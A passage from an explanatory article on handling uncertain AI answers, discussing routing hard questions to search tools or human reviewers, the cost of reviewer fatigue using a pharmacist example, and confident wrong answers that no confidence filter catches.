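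Routing also changes which models are useful. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had little knowledge but often declined to answer, may suit systems that pass hard questions to other tools. They add that a model still needs some knowledge to search well, because it has to recognise an acronym or the context before it can write a sensible query.

Passing doubtful answers to a person works the same way, but people cost far more than searches. On the stronger model in the earlier worked example, a filter flagged 230 of 1,000 answers, and only 40 of those were errors. A pharmacist reviewing the flagged answers would approve nearly five correct ones for every error found, and might start approving answers without checking them. Even that rate could be acceptable for drug doses, where an error matters far more than a few minutes of a pharmacist's time, but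 it plainly isn't for trivia.

Search and review don't help with errors that are never flagged. In both versions of the example, 50 of the wrong answers reach the user because the model's confidence in them is high enough to pass the threshold. To catch those errors, a system would also have to check the confident answers, or at least a random sample of them.
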